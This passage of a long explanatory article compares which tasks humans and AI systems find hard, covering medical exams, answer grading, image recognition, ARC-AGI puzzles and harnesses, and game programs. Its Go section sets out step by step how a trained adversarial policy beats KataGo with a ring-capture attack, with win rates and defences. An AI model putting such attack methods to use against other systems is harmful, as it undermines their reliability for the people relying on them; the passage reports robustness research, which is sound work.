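The paper also reports a "machine consensus", meaning that the models' guesses about difficulty agreed more with each other than with the students' results, especially among the stronger models. A model's guesses hardly predicted its own failures, so this consensus does not mean that the models failed the same questions. When a model got one question wrong and another right, it had rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56% of the time on average. GPT-5 did best, at 67%. The models may share a stereotype of what a hard question looks like, since they learned from much of the same text.

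Asking a model to play a weak student didn't help much either. Its accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, so it still didn't perform like a weak student. Averaging GPT-5's guesses over several such roles raised its mean correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, but Li and colleagues attributed this to averaging out noise.

Newer models predict difficulty better on some exams. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 201 questions from the same USMLE set and found a correlation of 0.44, against GPT-5's 0.36 on the full set. On an exam for physician assistants, Claude Opus 5 reached 0.49. But on US school maths questions, *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found correlations between −0.14 and 0.14 for every model asked directly to estimate difficulty. Greater ability may even make difficulty harder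 to judge. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) used a large reading and writing test and found that all the models did poorly at identifying the hard questions, and that GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were.

### The German medical exams

The best data on models' own mistakes come from Germany. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), written in collaboration with the institute that sets the exams, draws on 24 exams from 2019 to 2024 and the results of almost 120,000 sittings, or about 5,000 per exam. Students take the first licensing exam after two years of medical school and the second after five.

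The institute doesn't publish its questions openly, so models are less likely to have memorised them. A memorised question is easy for a model however hard it is for people, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The institute also reviews questions that students challenge, and Cirkel and colleagues left out the 195 it had removed from scoring.

Thirteen models answered the text-only questions. The rank correlation between the share of students who failed a question and the share of models that failed it was 0.32 on the first exam (3,227 questions) and 0.33 on the second (3,244 questions). With this many questions, the choice of questions adds little uncertainty, and the 95% confidence intervals extend only about 0.03 on either side.

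Cirkel and colleagues then called a question human-hard if at most 30% of students got it right, and model-hard if at least two of the ten largest models got it wrong.

| | First exam | Second exam |
|---|---|---|
| Human-hard questions | 128 | 197 |
| Students' average score on them | 22% | 19% |
| Best model's score on them | 99% | 98% |
| Model-hard questions | 93 | 323 |
| Students' average score on them | 56% | 63% |
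| Questions in both groups | 12 | 40 |

Each question has five options, so the students did about as well on the human-hard questions as if they had guessed. The best models got nearly all of those questions right. On the model-hard questions, students did only somewhat worse than their average for the whole text-only set, which was 71% on the first exam and 75% on the second.

The two groups share more questions than they would if the rankings were unrelated. Because both groups are small, chance alone would produce only about 4 shared questions on the first exam and 20 on the second. The actual overlap was about three times that on the first exam and twice that on the second. The paper describes the overlap as limited, and most of the questions in each group are missing from the other. This fits a weak positive correlation, and the higher-than-chance overlap shows that the agreement extends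 to the hardest questions.

It's less clear what makes a question hard for one side only. Cirkel and colleagues gave five of the models ten questions from each mismatched group, without saying how they chose them, and asked what the questions had in common. In the second exam, the questions that were hard only for models seemed to involve choosing the right next step in a realistic case, sometimes with a legal or ethical side. Those that were hard only for students required recognising a specific pattern or recalling a narrow fact. This is plausible, since models have read far more medical text than any student, but the evidence is weak because the models were describing questions that some of them had failed, and no human expert checked the descriptions. The models' instructions also didn't mention that the exam was German, which might explain some of their mistakes about rules and procedures.

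Rankings can agree more when they compare whole subjects than when they compare individual questions. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) tested three models on 184 questions from the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The models did very well in humanities and much worse in natural sciences and maths, where Brazilian students also do worse. According to the paper, the cause is probably different, because language models may do better in humanities simply because they are good with language. With only four subjects, the match could also be a coincidence.

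### Marking answers and judging summaries

People and models agree even less about which questions are hard to mark. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short written answers. A question counts as hard for people if two human markers often disagree on it, and as hard for models if their marks often differ from the human ones. Hardy found no relation between the two measures.

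The clearest example is a question that asks for one character trait of Rose, a girl in a story, and a detail that supports it. Human markers agreed on this question more than on any other, with a score of 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The best model reached 0.73 and GPT-4 reached 0.50. Some children had written that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", and the models often failed to distinguish a passing emotion or an action from a character trait.

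However, all 890 results concern the same ten questions. With so few questions, even a true correlation of 0.4 would be easy to miss, and testing more models on them wouldn't fix that.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used many more items. Eight people had rated 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and seventeen small open models rated them too. Cong and colleagues used an extended Rasch model to estimate how good each summary was and how strict each judge was, then measured how far the actual ratings strayed from what those estimates predicted. A summary counted as hard to judge if its ratings strayed a lot.

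People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.37) but hardly at all about which judgments were hard (0.09). With only the three expert raters and the larger models included, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for difficulty stayed at 0.09. Models had more trouble with consistency (checking claims against the article), and people had more trouble with coherence.

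Noise in the human ratings probably explains some of this weak agreement. Each difficulty value for people is based on at most eight ratings, and a few careless ones could make an easy summary look hard. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the models that companies now use as judges.

### Images

Images raise the error rate on exam questions for both students and models, but proportionally much more for models. On the first German exam, students got 29% of the text-only questions wrong and 36% of those with images, an increase of about a quarter. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate was seven times as high on the questions with images, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 23 times as high. Gemini still scored 97% and Claude 83%, both better than the average student.

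Research on photographs has a longer history of comparing mistakes image by image. The usual measure is *error consistency*, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020. *LAION-C* (2025) describes it as the agreement between two solvers beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond that level.

Suppose a person and a model each get 90 out of 100 images right. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 81 images and both to be wrong on 1, so they would agree on 82. If they instead share 4 of their 10 mistakes, they agree on 88. That is 6 more than expected, out of a possible 18, so the error consistency is 0.33. In *LAION-C*, the values for people and models were between 0.15 and 0.45.

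*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compares values like these with the agreement between pairs of people, using photographs blurred, faded or otherwise distorted. It groups the distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. The grouping matters because clear photographs produce too few mistakes to compare, and people only guess on the worst distortions.

No type of model agreed with people as closely as two people agreed with each other. Models trained on both pictures and text came closest overall. Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks, the older design that led the field in the 2010s, but their mistakes were less like people's when the distortion was mild. So a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have a difficulty ranking closer to people's. The study's models included CLIP and BLIP, which are several years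 old, and newer ones could match people more closely.

Xu and colleagues also found that most people failed on the same images when the distortions were mild, but that mistakes varied more from person to person as the distortions got stronger. Strongly distorted images therefore have no single human ranking for a model to match.

Researchers also measure how hard an image is for people by timing them. In *How hard can it be?* (2017), people said whether a photograph contained a certain kind of object, such as a chair. About 80% of pairs of images were in the same order of difficulty for the average person as for the whole group. In 2023 David Mayo and colleagues proposed *minimum viewing time*, the time an image has to stay on the screen for most people to recognise what it shows. They found that popular test sets consist mostly of images that people recognise after a very brief flash, so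 a high score on them is little evidence of how well a machine handles harder images.

Images that people find equally easy with unlimited time can differ in difficulty when viewing time is limited. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) used tiny crops of photographs that become unrecognisable if trimmed further. People could recognise the crops, but needed far longer than the 50 milliseconds that were enough for the full pictures. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes recognising objects in unusual poses as very easy for people with unlimited time, who took two seconds on average. Whether an upside-down chair counts as hard for people therefore depends on how long they can look at it.

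Some newer image models can also spend more time on some pictures than on others. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) tested 100 small networks of this kind on 10,000 images. It measured an image's difficulty by how much people disagreed about what it showed. Difficulty correlated at 0.57 with people's reaction times but only 0.16 with the time the networks used. The second correlation is much weaker than the match de Varda and colleagues found between people's thinking time and models' written reasoning on reasoning problems.

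### Why the correlations are so low

People and models may agree more than these numbers suggest, because several features of the tests push the correlations down.

The most obvious problem is the ceiling effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro made only 12 mistakes on the 3,227 text-only questions in the first German exam, so the other 3,215 tie for easiest. Even if those 12 had been the hardest questions for students, the rank correlation for this model would have been only 0.11. Averaging over 13 models helps, but most of the information then comes from the weaker models.

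Ties alone can't explain the lowest correlation, though. On the USMLE questions in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, nearly all the models solved the same three-quarters of the questions. Even with all of those tied, the correlation could have been about 0.75 if the other questions were in the right order, but it was 0.13.

Right and wrong answers are also a crude measure. A model gets the same mark whether it gives the correct option a probability of 99% or 40%, as long as it gives every other option less. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recorded the probability that each of 13 models gave to the correct option. For the best model on each measure, right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.27 with difficulty for people on both medical exams, while the probabilities had correlations of 0.33 on the USMLE and 0.39 on the physician assistant exam. Choosing the best of 13 models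 inflates all of these figures somewhat, but the probabilities clearly contain information that is missing from the right and wrong answers.

Examiners leave out questions that nearly everyone would get right or wrong, and this narrow range of difficulty also weakens the correlation, as it does with METR's tasks. If the true correlation over a wide range of questions is 0.6, and an exam's questions vary only half as much in difficulty for people, the correlation within the exam would be about 0.35. The narrow range may be one reason El Assadi and colleagues found a higher correlation when they compared whole kinds of task in HUME.

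Flawed answer keys can raise or lower the correlation between the human and machine rankings. If the official answer is plainly wrong, strong students and models both lose the mark, so the question looks hard for everyone and the correlation rises. But if a question has two defensible answers, the models may all choose the one marked wrong while half the students choose the other, so the question looks very hard for models and only average for people. When models make few real mistakes, a handful of such questions can determine much of the machine ranking, which is one reason researchers have made cleaned versions of some benchmarks.

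Statisticians have a standard correction for noise. The *reliability* of a difficulty ranking is how well it would correlate with a second ranking made in the same way, for example from another group of students of the same size. The formula is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability for people × reliability for models)

If the reliability were 0.9 for the students and 0.5 for the models (numbers chosen only for illustration), the German figure of 0.32 would correspond to a real agreement of about 0.48, which is 0.32 divided by the square root of 0.9 × 0.5. Noise would then have made the measured agreement about a third lower than the real agreement.

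The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliability for models. It would be 0.38 if that reliability were 0.8, and 0.75 if it were 0.2. With about 5,000 students per exam, the reliability for people is probably above 0.9, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the models. Researchers could estimate the reliability for models by splitting them into two random halves and correlating the halves' rankings. If that correlation were 0.33, the reliability for the full set would be about 0.5.

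There is some evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) gave people and models six tests of reading charts. It split the human results into random halves to estimate the highest correlation that their noise would allow. Every model fell well short of that limit on every test, so the models' mistakes differed from people's by more than this noise would explain. GPT-4V, from 2023, came closest when the comparison included questions that some models hadn't validly answered.

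### What a decisive study would need

The German exams provide most of what is needed on the human side, with thousands of students per question and a reviewed answer key. Separate results for two groups of students, such as those at different universities, would make the exams more useful by providing a standard of comparison for the models.

Getting enough models is the harder part. If 13 models give a reliability of 0.5, reaching 0.9 would take about 117 models of the same sort, all different enough not to count as copies of each other. Running the same model many times is easier but adds less information because, as Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's tasks, a system usually either succeeds every time or fails every time. Recording the probability of each answer, where companies make it available, would provide more information from each model.

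The models also have to fail often enough to produce a ranking. Weaker models would do so, but the result would apply only to weaker models. Harder questions would keep the best models in the study, but most people would then be guessing. For now, questions with images are the most promising solution. On the first German exam, Claude Opus 4.6 got 24 of the 3,227 text-only questions wrong, but 91 of the 520 questions with images.

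## Puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines

The makers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles for comparing people with AI, look for tasks that people can do and machines can't, whereas examiners choose their questions with only people in mind. The AI researcher François Chollet started the series in 2019, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs it. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its technical report on the latest version, the foundation says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence, and expects to need new versions as AI improves.

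Because the series includes only tasks designed to be easy for people and hard for machines, a low machine score on it is no evidence of how the difficulty rankings for people and machines compare in general. But the series can show how hard such tasks are to find and how long they stay hard for machines.

### A puzzle from each version

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) uses coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, green lines cross a black grid, and the areas they enclose turn yellow. Solving it takes no schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the difference between inside and outside. Chollet wanted a test that nobody could pass from memory, so each puzzle has its own rule and few examples.

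ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps this format, but its puzzles combine several rules or use symbols. In one, a key shows shapes with different numbers of holes, each in its own colour, and the solver has to give other shapes the colour that matches their number of holes. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and has up to seven actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In one game, LS20, players have to discover that they are carrying a symbol, that touching certain markers rotates or recolours it, and that it must match a target. Their energy is also limited, and each refuelling station works only once. Every game has at least six levels, and the later levels combine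 what players learned in earlier ones. The foundation wanted to test whether a player can explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan.

The foundation screened each game to ensure that some people could finish it and that random button-pressing would almost never succeed. It selected against AI mainly through its choice of format, which it changes once models have mastered the old one.

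### How long each version stayed hard

ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for machines for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without first reasoning did badly, however large they were. In 2024 the best competition score reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's first reasoning models made rapid progress.

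ARC-AGI-2 was harder than ARC-AGI-1 for both people and machines. The 2025 competition winner scored 24%, less than half the best entry's score on ARC-AGI-1 a year earlier. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6% and the best system for repeatedly refining a model's answers scored 54%. By March 2026, The Decoder considered both versions effectively saturated.

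Practice may explain part of this, since the people the foundation tested had never practised the puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, however, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

ARC-AGI-3 went from almost impossible to almost solved in less than six months. The best of four leading models scored 0.5% at launch. Two later ones, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The table gives some of the main results since then. A provider's harness uses the model company's own system for keeping track of earlier work.

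| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation announced on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. The top ARC-AGI-2 entry scored 91.25%, nearly four times the previous year's winning score. ARC Prize explains that competition entries have no internet access, so they can't use commercial models such as GPT or Claude.

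### How easy the games are for people

The foundation tested each game on about ten members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt each. It accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. On that basis it calls ARC-AGI-3 100% solvable by humans. As with ARC-AGI-2, this is true of groups but is little guide to how a typical person would do.

Requiring only two out of ten players to finish a game is a low standard. If every player had a 20% chance of finishing, at least two of the ten would finish 62% of the time. Even if the chance were only 10%, the game would pass 26% of the time. Designers could also revise a game that failed and test it again.

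ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. People finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and in 15 of the games most attempts failed. Here are some of the games:

| Game | Attempts | Finished | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| R11L | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| CD82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| TR87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| LS20 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| LP85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
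| SP80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| BP35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

The share is probably lower for the private games, which determine the official scores, because the foundation made them significantly harder for both people and AI.

These figures may make the games look harder than they are. In BP35, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels, though only two finished. Players also had little reason to persist, since they earned $115 to $140 for attending and only $5 more for each game they finished. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had 20. But the foundation left out attempts of 30 actions or fewer and sessions in which people rushed without really trying, and these exclusions make the games look easier.

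The games are easy in that they require no special knowledge and the people who finish one typically need about eight minutes. On its preview page, *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had asked the public for games that people could pick up in under a minute, and many of the final games may meet that standard. But most of the public games are fairly hard if difficulty is measured by the share of people who fail.

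### The efficiency score

The foundation scores AI systems by how many actions they need compared with people. For each completed level the formula is:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an AI that needs twice as many actions as people to finish a level gets only 25% of the credit. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game the first level is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21.

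At launch, the human action count for each level came from the second-best player. On one level this rewarded luck, because a wrong guess at the start could make the best result impossible. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player among those who completed the level. It also began to give extra credit for being more efficient than people, up to 1.15 times their efficiency, so that one poor level no longer ruins the score for an otherwise excellent game. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

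Critics complained, with some justification, that this way of scoring exaggerated the gap. Headlines compared the models' scores of under 1% with 100% for people, but people get 100% by definition. Under the same rules, the players in San Francisco would have scored much less. The foundation's data show how far every player got in the five public games with exactly ten attempts. In those games, the levels they completed would have limited their average score to about 67%, before any deduction for wasted moves.

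But the gap between people and AI was still large in March. The foundation stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions as people need on a level, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. Since Opus 4.6 scored only 0.5%, it must have completed at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels counting for more. A fairer headline would have compared the 67% for people with at most 12.5% for Opus 4.6, though the 67% comes from easier games.

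The score favours machines in one respect. It counts only the moves made in the game, so a program can first try out thousands of moves in a simulation without penalty.

### The same model with a different harness

In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved a long-standing conjecture in mathematics, did so badly at simple two-dimensional games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to the harness. One kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves. The other was compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep using it. On the public leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of the game CD82, which 8 of 11 people finished. With the new settings, Sol completed all six levels, although the model itself had not changed.

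GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves, while the provider's harness, in this case OpenAI's, preserves the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's score in the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. In OpenAI's harness, effort made little difference. Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. So the games were hard for Astra in the standard harness mostly because it lost track of its earlier work.

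Constantin also points out that many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models with each other, because they all play under the same conditions. The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The foundation originally wanted no harness on its official leaderboard, because it didn't want to reward human designers for building in strategies for these games. That objection applies much less to a general way of keeping a model's reasoning.

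Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built one that helps a model learn a game's rules roughly as a scientist would:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness checks the program against every move so far and reports any wrong predictions.
3. The model uses the program to search for a plan, without spending any moves.
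4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as something unexpected happens.

On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, and 99.2% in Schema, where it finished all 25 games with 57% as many actions as the human baseline. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's score rose similarly, from 30% to 100%, in NVIDIA's own agent system.

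Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema to see which ones mattered. On ten games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full system and between 52.4% and 62.3% with one part missing. On one level of LS20, the version without planning tools had a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves so far, yet it took 233 actions to complete the level, compared with 65 for the full version. The model had the rules right but struggled to plan an efficient route. On another level, in the version that didn't stop at surprises, the model assumed that refuelling stations could be reused, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy.

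Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness. The foundation doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress, and to show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. But any memorised solutions would presumably have helped Fable 5 in Claude Code too, so the 40-point gain is better evidence than the 99.2% score. Ordinary search algorithms also contribute to the result, because they do much of the planning in Schema.

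### Whether people and models find the same games hard

A rank correlation across the 25 public games would be the natural way to compare human and machine difficulty, and some published results give an indication of what it might show. Zeng and colleagues chose the ten games that took people the most actions to finish. In Schema, Opus 4.8 scored 86.1% on all 25 games and, in a separate run, 72.9% on those ten. If the two runs are comparable, it averaged about 95% on the other 15, so the games that took people the most actions were also harder for the model. However, the ten-game run had a limit of 2,000 actions per game, which may explain some of the difference.

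The harness can also affect whether two games differ in difficulty for a model. Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University built a harness that lets a model search its past moves with code. Without it, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on both BP35 and a version of TR87. With it, the model still scored 0% on BP35, which few people finished, but scored 97.1% on TR87, which half of people finished. The game that was harder for people was then also harder for the model, which a test in the standard harness would not have shown. Two games are too few to establish a pattern.

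The human data are also too noisy to show precisely how closely the difficulty rankings of people and models agree. Nearly every game has only 10 to 15 human attempts, so chance alone would produce about half of the variation between games in the share of people who finish, and the reliability of the human ranking is about 0.5. Even if a model's ranking had no noise and its true correlation with the human ranking were 1, the measured correlation would be only about 0.7. The best models' results no longer rank the games well either, because these models finish almost all of them.

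### Other tests with human baselines

DiG-bench, from August 2026, is a set of games whose rules are hidden in short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. In one game, the player finds out which strings satisfy a secret rule and then classifies new ones, losing a life for each mistake. Each game was solved on the first attempt by at least one person, an even lower bar than ARC-AGI-3's. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best model in the benchmark's own tests won 71.4% of all games but only 40% in the two hardest of the seven tiers. By September, GPT-6 Astra had won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and all 21 with Schema.

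In MazeBench, players explore and collect gems over tens of thousands of moves. Its human baseline is much higher than that of ARC-AGI-3 because it is the median of the 50 best players rather than the median finisher. Astra reached this baseline with Schema. "Human level" therefore means something different in each benchmark, and in neither does it mean the level of a typical person.

Visual puzzles have remained hard for machines for longer. On ClockBench, the best model was still well behind people in September 2026, despite a year of rapid progress.

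### Whether these puzzles reveal a lasting difference

The best argument that difficulty differs between people and machines is that designers have three times built tests that people could pass and the models of the day could not. Each time, models had already done well on tasks that seemed much harder. A gap also remains in the standard harness, where the best score is 81.2%. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called Astra's success impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but wrote that nobody yet knows how robust the ability behind it is. He expects such models to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

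Cost is another remaining difference. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it played each of the 55 semi-private games once. The people in San Francisco received about $15 for each game they tried.

But none of the gaps lasted, and the most recent one closed fastest. Astra now uses fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, even though people were expected to be better at learning a new game in few moves. If the gaps on all three versions had the same cause, engineers could largely remove it with more training and better memory.

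The puzzles have also become harder for people. People took about half a minute per puzzle in the first version and about five minutes in the second, and most people who try a public game in the third don't finish it. Part of the increase comes from the switch to games, but self-contained puzzles that are easy for people and hard for the best models also seem to be getting harder to find. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and, Faisal reports, wants it to test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas, which most people would also find hard.

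## Game programs that beat champions and fail in simple positions

The best Go and chess programs have been far stronger than any person for years, but they badly misjudge some positions that a beginner can get right. When a model fails at an ARC game, the cause could be the model, its harness or a game that is harder than it looks. There is much less doubt with Go and chess, because the programs are so strong and the right answer can be proved in many positions.

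### The weakness in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is the strongest free Go program. Its neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates the chance of winning. A search then uses those estimates to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

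KataGo's weakness involves groups that form a closed ring. An attack on it goes like this:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and the surrounding stones join up in a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

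*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes one such game. The attacker began setting up the bait on move 20 and encircling the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most of these games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until very late, often until one move before it loses the ring.

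### How a weak program learned to beat a strong one

Wang and colleagues found the attack by training another program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but the attacker played only against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from the attacker's own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict the reply to a move. Because the attacker started with random play, they first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

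The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by making KataGo pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker, which learned the ring attack with about 14% as much computation as was used to train KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
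|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had blundered with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

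The attacker itself is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

People can use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose. By comparison, the professional Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another Go program, and other people have since used the attack against several other programs.

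### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then stopped winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the improved KataGo, and against two other defences:

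| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then training KataGo against it | 65,536 | 42% |
| Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used some version of the ring attack. To people, the versions look much alike and are about equally easy to stop, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each one separately.

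The defences helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Another attacker beat the version from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Pelrine also beat the December 2023 version by hand, but KataGo had only one visit per move in the game that *Adversarial policies in Go* presents.

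Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it worked less well with more search.

A newer network design, *ResTNet* (2024), combines convolutional and transformer layers, and it significantly reduced the success of a ring attacker that had been winning 70.44% of the time. Tseng and colleagues describe the design as more robust but still vulnerable. Stopping an existing attacker is also easier than stopping new ones, as Wu's defence had already stopped existing attackers before new ones got round it. KataGo's training has continued since these tests, so the current version may be harder to beat.

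### Ladders

Go programs had trouble with simple tactics long before the ring attack. A *ladder* is often the first tactic a beginner learns. One player threatens to capture a group, the other extends it by one stone to escape, and the first player threatens it again. The pattern repeats diagonally across the board. If the fleeing group runs into the edge, the attacker captures it, but if it reaches a friendly stone, it usually escapes. Since each side has only one sensible move each turn, a person can follow the diagonal by eye. According to xela's *How LZ reads out ladders*, a program that has to search may need to look about 60 moves ahead to follow a ladder across the whole board.

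Facebook AI's Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Facebook AI (2019) also tested it on 100 ladders. According to the program's paper, quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, it still made mistakes with ladders late in training, and quadrupling the search reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

Wu solved most of the problem in KataGo by writing a separate routine that reads ladders and passes the result to the network. But *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (2021) describes a position in which newer KataGo networks still misjudged a ladder despite a lot of search, although an older one had judged it correctly. Programmers can also write such a routine only for a weakness they know about, and nobody had known that rings could be used to beat KataGo consistently.

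### Fortresses in chess

In chess, a *fortress* is an arrangement that the stronger side can't break into, so the game is a draw even if that side has many more pieces. Fortresses are common in closed positions, where locked pawns leave the pieces little room to move.

In 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose published an extreme example. White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. According to Friedel (2017), in *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?*, the Penrose Institute said that a chess program would normally consider this a win for Black, but that an average human player should see that a draw is possible. The reasoning is short:

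- Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns can't move, because they block one another and White's pawns hold them in.
- Black's bishops can move, but all three are on dark squares. White's pawns are on light squares, and White's king can stay on light squares too, so the bishops can never attack anything.
- White therefore only has to keep moving the king from one light square to another, without capturing a rook, which would let Black's other pieces out.

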